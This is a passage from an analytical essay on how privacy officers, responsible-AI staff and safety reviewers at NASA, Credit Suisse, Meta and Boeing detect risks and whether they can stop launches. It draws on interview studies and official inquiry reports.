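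In 2018, Waldman questioned whether companies had fully carried out the privacy officers' vision, but said his results did not challenge Bamberger and Mulligan's. He goes further in his 2021 book, *Industry Unbound*, arguing that privacy departments serve their companies' interest in data even when the staff sincerely want to protect users. During nearly four years of fieldwork at technology companies, he interviewed employees, in-house lawyers, founders and investors, surveyed privacy staff and engineers, and observed design work.

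Part of Waldman's (2021) explanation is ordinary management power. Companies cut privacy budgets, place privacy staff under unhelpful bosses, separate them from other departments, and use threats and pressure to silence them. The other part is habit. Companies give staff tasks based on a narrow idea of privacy, usually that users should receive a notice and make a choice. After enough checklists and standard forms, the staff come to see completing the form as protecting privacy. In the chapter *Privacy's Discourses*, Waldman argues that narrow definitions lead even employees who consider themselves privacy advocates to serve a business built on extracting data.

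If Waldman is right, a privacy officer may fail to block a launch without ever feeling pressure to approve it. Suppose an app shows a consent screen and then records where its users go all day. A reviewer who asks what users would expect might object, but one who has learned to ask whether they saw a consent screen will approve it. The auditors and advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiments took their client's side after a few lines of instruction, so years inside a company could plausibly have a similar effect.

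### Whether both can be right

The two research projects differ in whom they studied, where and when:

| | Bamberger and Mulligan | Waldman |
|---|---|---|
| Main interviewees | Leading privacy officers, then regulators, engineers and other specialists | Engineers and outside lawyers, then privacy staff, in-house lawyers, founders and investors |
| Place | United States, then four European countries | Mainly the American technology industry |
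| Period | Findings published from 2011 to 2015 | Interviews from 2016, book published in 2021 |
| Main question | How companies manage privacy and why | Whether privacy work changes products |

Much of the disagreement could come from these choices. Bamberger and Mulligan began with people the profession admired, in a range of industries, so they probably saw privacy departments at their best. Waldman studied an industry that earns money from personal data and used well-known failures as examples. A privacy officer might have substantial influence at a bank but little at a social network. Neither approach can show how often a typical privacy department changes a product.

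Each study also relied on incomplete evidence. Privacy officers may overstate how far their policies reach, and engineers may not know that a privacy officer changed a project before it reached them. Waldman's examples are products that launched, and if a privacy officer had quietly stopped a worse one, the public and most of the engineers would not have heard of it.

Waldman found that many privacy staff personally held broader views of privacy than their companies expressed in legal arguments and products. The privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan studied could therefore have described their own views honestly while their companies did something else. This explanation would reconcile most of the findings, and it fits the field studies of banks, where risk officers had regular access to the board but could not always make it act.

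Researchers still disagree about the effect of vague laws. Bamberger and Mulligan think vagueness gave American and German privacy officers room to use their judgement and aim higher than the legal minimum. Waldman thinks it lets companies interpret the law to suit themselves. Vagueness can have either effect, depending on who has more power inside the company. A privacy officer whom the chief executive is afraid to lose can use a vague law to set strict rules, but one who depends on the product division for a budget probably can't.

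Other privacy scholars have taken Waldman's criticism seriously, but not all accept his conclusion. Paul Ohm reviewed the book very favourably in *Why Bad Privacy Happens to Good People* (2022). In TeachPrivacy's *Ari Waldman Interview*, Solove agrees that privacy programmes have serious shortcomings but still considers many programmes a good thing. These positions are compatible if a programme prevents many small harms but rarely stops a profitable product.

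Both sides agree that pressure from outside the company helps. The American officers told Bamberger and Mulligan that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had strengthened their position, and some owed their jobs to its cases against their employers. Waldman found that companies that had faced strong regulatory action were better at building privacy into their designs. Regulators have taken some of their strongest action against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

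### Meta's product risk reviews

In 2019 Facebook (now Meta) agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty to settle the FTC's claims that it had broken an earlier promise about users' privacy. The settlement order, which lasts 20 years, also required the company to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch and to document its decisions. Facebook had to appoint compliance officers whom only an independent committee of its board could remove, so that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, could not dismiss them. Zuckerberg and the officers had to certify the company's compliance regularly.

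The order addressed several weaknesses that the field studies describe. Product teams could not lawfully skip the review, and the compliance officers did not depend on the chief executive for their jobs. But the company still judged its own risks, and the order did not require the FTC to approve each launch. The protection against dismissal covered only the compliance officers, not everyone who reviewed products.

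In May 2025 NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. These covered privacy, harm to young people, and harm from violent or false content. Until then, human reviewers had done almost all of the assessments, and product teams could not release an update without their approval. Under the new system, a team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision from an AI system, listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team would then confirm that it had met those requirements. People would still review some projects, but not by default, and the product team would often decide whether to request a human review.

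Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and still used human expertise for new and complex ones. It said the change would speed up decisions and that it audited the automated ones. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that there was room for some automation but that too much would make the reviews worse. He pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not mainly judge them on privacy.

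Meta's argument has some support. The DORA surveys found that routine outside approval slowed software teams without reducing failures, and a reviewer who no longer checks trivial updates has more time for dangerous ones. An automated system also applies the same rules every time, and its decisions aren't influenced by career concerns, as a human reviewer's might be. But the internal documents that NPR saw show that Meta was considering automating reviews in areas such as AI safety and risks to young people, which are hard to describe as generally low-risk.

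The result depends mainly on how well the system sorts the cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that human reviewers used to catch 60% of dangerous updates. With fewer cases to check, they now catch 80% of the dangerous updates that reach them, while the automated system catches 20% of those that don't. The company catches more dangerous updates than before only if more than two-thirds of them reach a human. If half do, it catches 50%. A product team that wants to launch quickly has a reason to describe its project as routine, and the people best able to notice a misleading description may never see it.

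The change also shifts the decision to launch from reviewers to product teams. Previously, a product team needed a reviewer's approval, so a reviewer could hold up a launch by withholding it. Now a team that satisfies the questionnaire can proceed unless someone intervenes. Waldman's criticism of privacy work that consists of filling out forms applies quite directly here, although only Meta's audits could show whether the automated decisions are worse.

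In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in the department that carried out these reviews. Its chief privacy officer for products, Michel Protti, told staff that automated controls had reduced the need for some roles, and the company said the restructuring reflected how mature its programme had become. The FTC order still required Meta to review products before launch, but the cuts left fewer people to do the reviews that Meta says still need human judgement.

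## Interviews with responsible-AI staff

Most people whose job is to make AI products fair, safe or ethical have had nothing comparable to the legal order that backed Facebook's privacy reviewers. Technology companies began hiring for this work, usually called responsible AI, in the late 2010s, and researchers soon started interviewing the staff. Four studies published between 2019 and 2024 describe the early years, and newer research shows what has changed since.

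### Volunteers who wanted a veto

Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States, in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). Eleven did responsible-AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model headed for launch. One volunteer, a data scientist, had seen ethical problems but said that "more senior people are making the decisions".

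The researchers then presented their early findings at a machine-learning conference, where 13 groups of four to six people discussed an imaginary AI company with the same problems. Several groups recommended a right of veto for individual employees (through whistleblower protection), for internal committees, and for outside investors and board members, with nobody able to overrule a decision to stop.

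Under the workshop's proposal, one strict reviewer is enough to stop a launch, whereas a manager at Alphacorp needed to find only one lenient lawyer. Suppose each of four reviewers would independently stop a dangerous product 30% of the time. Together they would stop 76% of dangerous products. But if each also wrongly stopped 5% of sound products, together they would stop about 19% of those, and nobody could correct the mistakes. The gain from adding reviewers would be much smaller if all four relied on the same description from the product team.

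The people at the workshop had chosen to attend an event on responsible AI, so their support for a veto is weak evidence of what executives would accept. It does show that people close to the work thought persuasion was not enough.

### Product managers control the time and money

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and attended about 40 hours of talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. The ethics staff said product managers held the power because they controlled a project's budget and schedule. Colleagues were mostly friendly until a recommendation threatened to delay a launch. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team's "getting in the way of somebody's product launch".

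Without that support, people who objected took the risk themselves. Companies based promotions on launches and business metrics, so a person who delayed a product could damage their own career and their colleagues'. One man, whom the researchers call Dave, left the company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected to be the person who told a team to "pull the plug" just before a launch, and he had no protection if he did. Interviewees said the pressure was often worse for people from marginalised backgrounds, who were also among the most committed to the work.

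The ethics staff also missed projects altogether. A director at a large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced there, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also asked product managers they knew at large technology companies, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. Product managers who don't know about such a team are unlikely to consult it, though six replies are too few to generalise from.

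Ethics staff tried to make up for this by building personal relationships, as supporters of the enabler role recommend, but frequent reorganisations broke those relationships. One intern had three bosses in three months. A reviewer who learns about dangers mainly through trusted colleagues can lose much of that information whenever the company moves people around.

### What a release process adds

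By 2023 some companies required an ethics review before release. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people between February and July 2023 who worked or had recently worked on AI ethics at eight companies. Half were at social media companies and half at companies that sell software to businesses. Some said reviews were optional at first, with staff "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part, and became compulsory once senior leaders supported them. Product teams then had to document risks and test results, and get approval from specific people at several stages. Reviewers could require essential changes before release and leave others for later.

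Compulsory review improves detection because product teams have to come to the reviewers. Ahlawat and colleagues found that it also strengthened the ethics staff's position in negotiations but did not always give them an effective veto. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined release procedures had three months to work on a major product before its launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

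The same scientist described a dispute over a generative AI product. The ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team considered them a selling point and kept them, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere as a compromise. Under Rosenbacke and colleagues' preferred measure, the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, this would count as a success for the reviewers, even though the disputed feature launched.

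For companies that measure bias automatically, Ahlawat and colleagues suggest a more revealing count, the number of times a company approved an update even though it exceeded an agreed limit. That number would be close to a count of overrides.

Many of the ethics staff did not think they should have the final say. At least nine of the 26 saw their main contribution as giving product teams accurate analysis. The applied scientist was frustrated when product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, yet said that leaving the decision to product managers was "the right way for it to be done". Some may have held this view because they knew they had no authority. Most of the staff never had a veto, so these interviews can't show that the enabler role took one away.

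Responsible-AI staff also had insecure jobs. One engineer said that the work of such teams "can be wiped out overnight", and several interviewees lost their jobs before or after their interviews. When money was short, product teams that had once cooperated with them sometimes stopped cooperating. Executives who can abolish a review team have power over its members even if none of them reports to a product manager.

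### Objections as a business case

Staff who cannot block a launch have to persuade someone who can, and they usually do so by appealing to revenue, reputation or regulation.

Staff who appeal to revenue present an ethical problem as a fault in the product. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and told them, "I'm here to help you make a better product." Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees said they argued that fixing a problem before launch was much cheaper than fixing it afterwards. People raised the risk to reputation by asking in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?", referring to the investigative news organisation. Ahlawat and colleagues found that a public crisis could temporarily give ethics staff much more control over a product.

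Regulation was the most effective argument in Ahlawat and colleagues' interviews. One interviewee said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any amount of disagreement from executives. The chemical company's lawyer interviewed by Nelson and Nielsen, however, said he could not forbid an illegal plan. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, asked 16 practitioners what had led companies to take responsible AI more seriously. The answers varied and conflicted, and the paper concluded that no strategy was guaranteed to succeed.

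Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, help explain why staff argue in these terms. They interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees, most of whom had some formal responsibility for ethics, and also drew on their own fieldwork in the industry. They identified three beliefs, which they call "logics", that shaped what ethics staff could do:

- Market fundamentalism is the belief that the market sets the limits of what a company can do. A research leader said people would ignore a review process that was a "massive roadblock" and added no value. An executive feared that following rules nobody else followed would put the company at a disadvantage, much like the firms in Bouvard and Lee's model.
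- Technological solutionism is the belief that every problem has a technical fix. It favours checklists and software tools, and makes it harder to argue that a company should not build a product at all.
- Meritocracy, in this setting, is the belief that people who have built successful products are the best judges of their effects. An engineer can then dismiss a possible harm as unrealistic.

Ethics staff often shared these beliefs or adopted them to win support. Metcalf and colleagues warn that a company can then complete its ethics procedures without questioning the habits that caused the problem.

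### Harms that the business case misses

The business case for preventing a harm is strong when the harm breaks the law, affects many customers or is likely to reach the news. A chatbot that insults people or invents facts will drive customers away, so a product team has its own reasons to fix it. Many of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed sincerely believed that a more ethical product was a better one, and for faults like these they were probably right.

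Presenting safety work as good for business works badly for harms that are legal, affect few people or cost a lot to fix. One engineer at a social media company wanted to promote better local content to help people take part in civic life. The product team resisted because this "little sliver of content" would not "move their top line goals". A manager who worked on fairness said that if a change carried no legal risk in the near future and made the product perform much worse, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

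The standard of proof can be very high. An intern told Ali and colleagues that his team at a large technology company had to show that leaving the platform unrestricted would cost more money than restricting it. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there.

Even perfect evidence might not have helped, because a company doesn't pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a feature would earn $10 million and has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of harm to the public. If that harm would cost the company $200 million in fines and lost sales, its expected loss is only $2 million, so the business case favours a launch. But the expected harm to the public is $50 million, five times what the feature would earn. The gap between the company's loss and the public's can be greatest for catastrophes, since a company cannot lose more than it is worth.

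A new law can narrow this gap by making the company pay, but it may also draw staff away from other problems. Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said their teams had shifted so far towards legal compliance that they lacked resources for explaining AI decisions and giving users more control. Measures that protect the company can also harm users. One interviewee pointed out that blocking words for particular identities may prevent offensive output but also makes those groups disappear from the product.

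### What has changed since 2023

Responsible-AI work has become more formal. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Recent studies describe specialised jobs, oversight boards, compulsory checklists and, at some leading firms, risk limits that an AI tool must meet before deployment. In one of the reviewed studies, Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought companies had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

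More than 120 of the 161 papers in the review mention that companies often give responsible-AI work low priority compared with other AI development. Staff still report resistance from leaders when the work costs money or delays a launch. The count covers the whole period and doesn't measure how low the priority was, so it can't show whether companies now give the work higher priority. It does suggest that the complaints in the early interviews were common. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the industry's failings.

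For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product roles in several countries. The product managers thought their job was to uphold standards set by senior leaders, and did not see themselves as the gatekeepers whom ethics staff had earlier described. Some assumed that specialists had already dealt with the risks. "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this," one said.

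If ethics staff think product managers decide whether to launch, and product managers think someone else has already approved the product, it may launch without anyone having judged its risks acceptable. This did not happen in the Discovery review because Griffin had to accept the risk himself.

Smith and colleagues say that delaying a launch requires incentives from the company, whereas a product manager can take small precautions alone. Their survey asked about other precautions, including adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Respondents whose company had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of doing such tests, which is less than 14 times the likelihood. If 5% of people without a policy ran the tests, for example, about 42% of those with one would. As with the banks' risk officers, a cautious company may be more likely both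 to have a policy and to run the tests.

### Who the interviewees were

Most of the staff in these studies worked on unfair treatment, harmful or false content, or explaining AI decisions. Few dealt with catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon. Reviewers of those risks might find it easier to get executives' attention because so much is at stake, or harder because they have no past disaster to point to. Researchers have begun to interview people closer to such risks. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes interviews with current and former scientists at leading AI companies and covers decisions about deployment. But research scientists do not necessarily review releases.

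Frustrated people may also be more willing to give interviews. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Ahlawat and colleagues deliberately included people who had left the field within the past three years. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so cases where staff blocked a launch are probably missing too.

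These biases could make responsible-AI staff look weaker than they are. Smith and colleagues' interviews with product managers are a partial check, because the managers had no ethics team of their own to defend. They too described promotions that depended on shipping products, and said that responsible use of AI needed clear support from senior leaders.

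## Inquiries into failures where reviewers did not stop the work

Interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to say. After a disaster, investigators can also read memos, minutes and test results from the time. Official reports on NASA, the bank Credit Suisse and the aircraft maker Boeing give unusually detailed accounts of what reviewers knew, whether they objected and who went ahead anyway.

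### Challenger and the silent safety programme

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two booster rockets, where rubber O-rings should have formed a seal. Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center was responsible for them.

In a teleconference the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers warned NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center that cold weather could freeze the O-rings and cause a disaster. Thiokol's executives and Marshall's project managers rejected calls for a delay, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the center. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, realised after many hours of testimony that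 no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. It titled its chapter about them "The Silent Safety Program".

Many of these staff worked for the people they were supposed to check. Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the head of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. At Kennedy Space Center, most safety groups reported to the supervisors who prepared shuttles for flight. NASA's chief engineer had overall responsibility for safety but only 20 staff, one of whom spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another a tenth.

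The safety staff had the data they needed to detect the danger but did not analyse it. Of the first nine shuttle flights, only one had O-ring damage or a gas leak in the type of joint that later failed. From the tenth flight through the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, more than half did. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's quality director, told the commission that if his staff had put the figures together, "the data just jumps off the page at you". Marshall's problem reports also wrongly listed the joint as having a working backup seal, and still did five weeks after the accident.

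Senior managers heard little about these problems. In 1983 NASA stopped requiring Marshall to report most of them to the shuttle program's managers at Johnson Space Center. Johnson's safety director, Martin Raines, had submitted the change, and he later explained that the old requirements were not productive once the shuttle was in regular operation. A safety director who cuts paperwork to help a program run smoothly is acting somewhat like an enabler. But the commission found no instruction to cut the requirements, and it said it was "difficult to understand" why Raines had done so.

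After severe O-ring damage on a shuttle flight in April 1985, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center placed a "launch constraint" on the next six flights, which meant the problem was serious enough to justify not launching. The flights went ahead, and Marshall never told the program's senior managers about the constraint, although the rules required it to.

The safety staff therefore did not detect the danger, and nobody found out whether they would have refused to approve the launch. Thiokol's engineers did detect it and objected, but their objection did not stop the launch. The commission blamed the booster's design and the decision to launch, as well as staff cuts, reporting lines and unclear rules for reporting problems. It believed that an effective safety organisation could have prevented the accident. That is plausible for the years when the damage was getting worse, but less so for the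 final night, when a safety representative might have lost the same argument the engineers lost.

### Columbia and the safety staff who depended on the program

The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office that reported directly to the administrator, had direct authority over safety throughout the agency and was independent of NASA's programs. NASA created the office in July 1986 but did not give its head that authority. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that when Columbia broke up in February 2003, safety staff across the agency still depended on programs for their funding.

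A program's budget affected how much safety work it could "buy" from a NASA center, so the shuttle program was paying the people who oversaw it. One manager at Johnson Space Center held four roles across the center, the program and headquarters, and had to independently assess his own activities. The head of the shuttle program was responsible for its overall safety and had one safety staff member.

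NASA's written policy sounded much stronger. In its first briefings to the board, the agency said that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". But the safety staff could not carry out their own detailed analyses, so they could only approve the program's conclusions or argue in a committee where the other side almost always knew more. They were like the uninformed principal in Aghion and Tirole's model, whose right to refuse changes very little.

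Foam had hit shuttles throughout 22 years of flights, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Film of Columbia's launch showed a strike unlike any before it. Engineers assessing the damage pressed for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, but managers decided they did not need them. Safety staff knew about the foam but not how dangerous it was, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they did not speak up.

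The Columbia accident board blamed NASA's culture and structure as much as the foam. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* reports that the board also blamed the White House, Congress and NASA headquarters for straining the shuttle program's budget and schedule.

Several changes at NASA in the 1990s resembled those that often accompany the enabler role. A 1996 contract gave one company responsibility for overseeing much of the shuttle's production and safety, while NASA kept what it called "insight" through reviews and metrics. The program cut mandatory inspection points by more than half. Kennedy placed its safety staff inside the directorate that prepared shuttles for launch, and the board warned that quality inspectors there could become too "familiar" with the work to judge it well. These changes weakened the reviewers through money, workload and placement within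 the group whose work they checked. Nobody appears to have told NASA's safety staff to become business partners, so calling them enablers is an interpretation made afterwards.

### An independent technical authority

The Columbia board recommended an independent technical authority, a body of engineers outside the shuttle programme with "complete control" over technical requirements and waivers, according to the executive summary published by Spaceflight Now. A waiver is permission to fly without meeting a requirement. Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board drew on the US Navy's submarine safety programme, among other examples.

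Under the old arrangement, a worried safety officer had to convince the program manager to stop. With the technical authority the board proposed, a program manager who could not meet a requirement would instead have to convince the authority's engineers to grant an exception. If the engineers were unsure, the requirement would stand. They would also understand the hardware well enough to judge when to refuse.

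The board predicted that the changes it recommended would be "internally resisted". BTW Media reports that NASA created independent engineering capacity, and that an outside task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next flight. When Discovery flew in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off another part of the tank, so NASA paused flights again to redesign it.

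The two no-go votes before Discovery's next flight, in 2006, show progress since Challenger, when safety staff were absent before the launch, and Columbia, when they were silent during the flight. But Griffin could still overrule the votes, so NASA had improved its ability to find problems and refuse approval more than its ability to make a refusal final. Its engineers also lacked the complete control over exceptions that the board had recommended.

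### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos, the firm that managed the investor Bill Hwang's fortune, collapsed in March 2021. Archegos had used the bank to make large bets on a few stocks, mainly through swaps, contracts that let it gain or lose as a stock's price moved without buying the stock. The bank required collateral, called margin, to cover its losses if Archegos could not pay.

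In 2019 Archegos asked Credit Suisse to accept less margin because another bank required less. Credit Suisse cut the margin rate on new swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5%. It also fixed the margin in dollars when each swap began, so as the stocks rose, the margin covered a smaller share of the position.

Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) describes two groups that reviewed the Archegos account. One set margin for hedge funds and sat inside the division that served them. The other, credit risk management, was separate from the business and set limits on how much the bank could lose. When the head of the first group died in February 2020, the bank replaced him with a sales and marketing manager who had no background in running a risk team. The new head had spent several years trying to keep Archegos happy, and he remained the division's main contact with it even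 though he was now responsible for demanding more margin from it.

Archegos soon went far over both of the bank's main limits. One limit was on "potential exposure", an estimate of how much the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted, leaving out the most extreme 5% of cases. The other was on the estimated loss in a hypothetical market fall.

| Date in 2020 | Measure | Exposure | Limit |
|---|---|---:|---:|
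| April | Potential exposure | Over $200 million | $20 million |
| 16 July | Severe market crash | Over $600 million | $250 million |
| 22 July | Severe market crash | $828 million | $250 million |
| August | Potential exposure | Almost $530 million | $20 million |
| 1 September | "Bad Week" in the market | Almost $500 million | $250 million |

The September figure uses a milder scenario because the risk staff had agreed, at the business's request, to stop judging Archegos by the severe one. In February 2021 the credit risk department raised the two limits to $50 million and $500 million. It had just lowered Archegos's credit rating, and its guidance capped potential exposure at $10 million for clients with the new rating.

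Some reviewers did object. The credit analyst who covered Archegos told his supervisor that the embedded team had lost everyone he would trust to "have a backbone", and that a salesperson still learning the job was running it. Credit risk staff took the account to a committee of senior executives in September 2020, but the committee set no deadline for reducing the risk and did not discuss Archegos again for almost six months.

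In February 2021 credit risk staff proposed asking Archegos for another $1 billion in margin. The business replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". Archegos eventually agreed to $500 million, most of which the bank already held. Meanwhile, engineers had calculated that Archegos would owe another $3 billion if the rules for its other trades applied to its swaps. The investigators found no evidence that the head of the embedded team shared that figure with the credit risk department. The $3 billion would have covered more than half of the bank's eventual loss if Archegos had been able and willing to pay it.

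The committee met again on 8 March and decided to request $250 million if talks with Archegos stalled, but the bank never collected it. Between 11 and 19 March, the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion of the gains on its trades, and both groups of reviewers approved the payments. Archegos defaulted a week later.

Detection mostly worked at Credit Suisse. Staff distrusted the potential exposure figures, and some committees received data more than a month old, but they had enough information to see the danger. The main failure was that risk staff did not say no to the business. The bank could demand more margin with three days' notice, but the business called this a "nuclear" option and never seriously considered it. Senior risk staff accepted half-measures and did not take the dispute to the top of the bank. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer recalled first hearing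 of Archegos on 24 March, so they had not overruled a refusal by risk staff. The bank lost about 340 times the $16 million it had earned from Archegos in 2020.

Four of the bank's directors oversaw the inquiry, and a law firm carried it out. Their report mainly blamed managers who put short-term profit ahead of risk, and said the risk department had "enabled" their indulgence of Archegos. It also blamed cost cutting and inexperienced staff. The inquiry had access to more than ten million documents and other data, but directors have a reason to blame people below them. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess* points out that the report did not discuss the legal duty of a board or chief executive to review quarterly risk reports. The bank removed nine executives, punished 23 people in all and recovered about $70 million in pay, according to Bloomberg.

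### Risk managers told to be more commercial

The word "enabled" in the Archegos report is a criticism of what the risk staff did, not a description of their job. Press reports provide better evidence of an enabler role at the bank. Morris, Kinder and colleagues (2021) spoke to six current and former managers for the Financial Times article *How Credit Suisse rolled the dice on risk management*. Several staff said that Lara Warner, the chief risk and compliance officer, and other executives had pushed both departments to be "more commercial" and "aligned" with traders and dealmakers. A person close to the bank said that Warner did not want the risk department to seem like an "academic ivory tower" that could dismiss business out of hand.

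Warner also removed more than 20 senior managers from the risk department, and some risk teams moved from an independent central group to report to the head of technology for the trading business. In October 2020 Warner, who headed the risk department, overruled risk managers who had advised against lending $160 million to Greensill Capital, a finance company. Greensill collapsed the following March, and the loan went into default.

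One person involved told Morris and colleagues that removing so many people created a culture in which risk staff would "not say 'no' to the business any more". If so, the treatment of Greensill could have contributed to the passivity over Archegos, since staff who see their colleagues overruled or removed have less reason to object the next time. The Archegos report does not make this connection. The newspaper's sources were anonymous and spoke mostly about Greensill, and some may have had grievances. Warner declined to comment.

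Credit Suisse is the only one of these cases with direct evidence that leaders asked reviewers to serve the business more closely. The change in language came with new reporting lines, the removal of experienced managers and an override, so the case does not show that the enabler role alone caused the collapse in refusals.

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The crashes drew attention to how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new aircraft. The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees do part of this work on its behalf under an Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing has more than 1,000 such employees, known as unit members. They approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft, and the rules require them to do this work independently of Boeing.

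In 2020 Congress ordered an outside review of the system (Koenig, 2024). The expert panel began work in March 2023, read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted over 250 interviews. Its findings appeared in February 2024 as the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. Congress had not asked the panel to investigate particular accidents, so the report does not establish whether unit members knew about the fault that caused the MAX crashes, or whether anyone objected, but it does describe what could happen to members who objected later.

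Boeing restructured the unit in 2021 to separate it from the design engineers and business divisions. The panel found that this reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. Some engineers in the unit had new supervisors "on paper" but had little or no contact with them and still reported to the old ones. An engineer's company supervisor, who influenced their pay and career, also took part in the yearly audit of their work for the FAA.

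Unit members told the panel about unwanted changes to their assignments. Some employees said they had not received an expected raise after bringing up safety concerns, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. Boeing responded that it strictly prohibits retaliation. The panel did not measure how often retaliation happened, but even rare retaliation may make a unit member hesitate to refuse.

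Refusals were also sometimes overruled. FAA staff described cases in which the agency's managers overruled both the unit members and the FAA's own oversight team by making agreements with Boeing without consulting them. Giving the unit members a completely separate salary would not have prevented this, because the regulator they represented overruled them.

The panel also found that Boeing had several systems for reporting safety concerns and that employees did not know which to use. Many distrusted the promise of anonymity and preferred to tell their manager, but the panel could not confirm that managers recorded and resolved these concerns. A manager might also have to investigate a complaint about their own part of the company.

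One finding supports having reviewers work closely with product teams. Some unit members and other engineers had become reluctant to discuss whether a design met the rules, and some people saw heated discussions as interference. The FAA panel thought that a lack of open discussion during design might be harming the engineering. It recommended that Boeing make clear that unit members can advise and mentor other engineers without giving up their independence. Rules that protect reviewers who refuse approval can evidently make problems harder to detect if people interpret them as a ban on talking.

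Boeing's unit members were not business enablers, although they were embedded in the company and depended on it for their careers. Their formal job was to represent the regulator, and the panel did not report that Boeing had redefined it as helping the business. The pressure on them came from managers' power over their pay and assignments. Senior executives had fairly weak incentives to prioritize product safety, which made up only about 4% of their annual bonus award for 2022.

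The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, a senator complained that interference was still happening and noted that the FAA had shortened Boeing's deadline for an action plan from six months to 90 days.

### The launches that nobody investigates

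Governments and companies set up inquiries after disasters. They rarely investigate products that launched safely because a reviewer persuaded the designers to fix a problem long before launch. Because of this selection bias, we can't reliably judge partner-style reviewers by how often they appear in inquiry reports.

Suppose companies make 1,000 risky launches (all figures here are invented). Partner-style reviewers check 800 of them, and 1% of those end in disaster. Separate reviewers with a veto check the other 200, and 2% of those end in disaster. The first group has eight disasters and the second has four. Inquiries would find partner-style reviewers in two-thirds of the disasters, even though the launches they checked were half as likely to fail. Investigators could discover this only by counting the successful launches too.

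Inquiries also leave out objections that were overruled without harm. If Discovery had been lost in 2006, the crossed-out sentences on its flight certificate would probably have become the most famous evidence in the case. Because it returned safely, few people have reason to study Griffin's decision. Studying only disasters therefore makes overrides look more dangerous than they are on average.

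Investigators know which warning mattered, an advantage the people at the time lacked. The Rogers Commission admitted that the O-ring trend was easy to recognise "in retrospect". By 2003 NASA's list of critical items included 5,396 separate hazards on the shuttle, and the shuttle would never have flown if a safety officer had demanded a halt over each one.

Two earlier judgements make the Columbia board's explanation more convincing, because they were written before the accident and so are less vulnerable to hindsight. In 1990 the US General Accounting Office concluded that NASA did not have an independent and effective safety organisation. In 2002 a task force said that NASA still had no truly independent safety function with the authority to halt a critical part of a mission. But outside experts did not all see the same danger. A panel that reviewed the shuttle's new contract in 1996 concluded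 that it had not created unacceptable risks.

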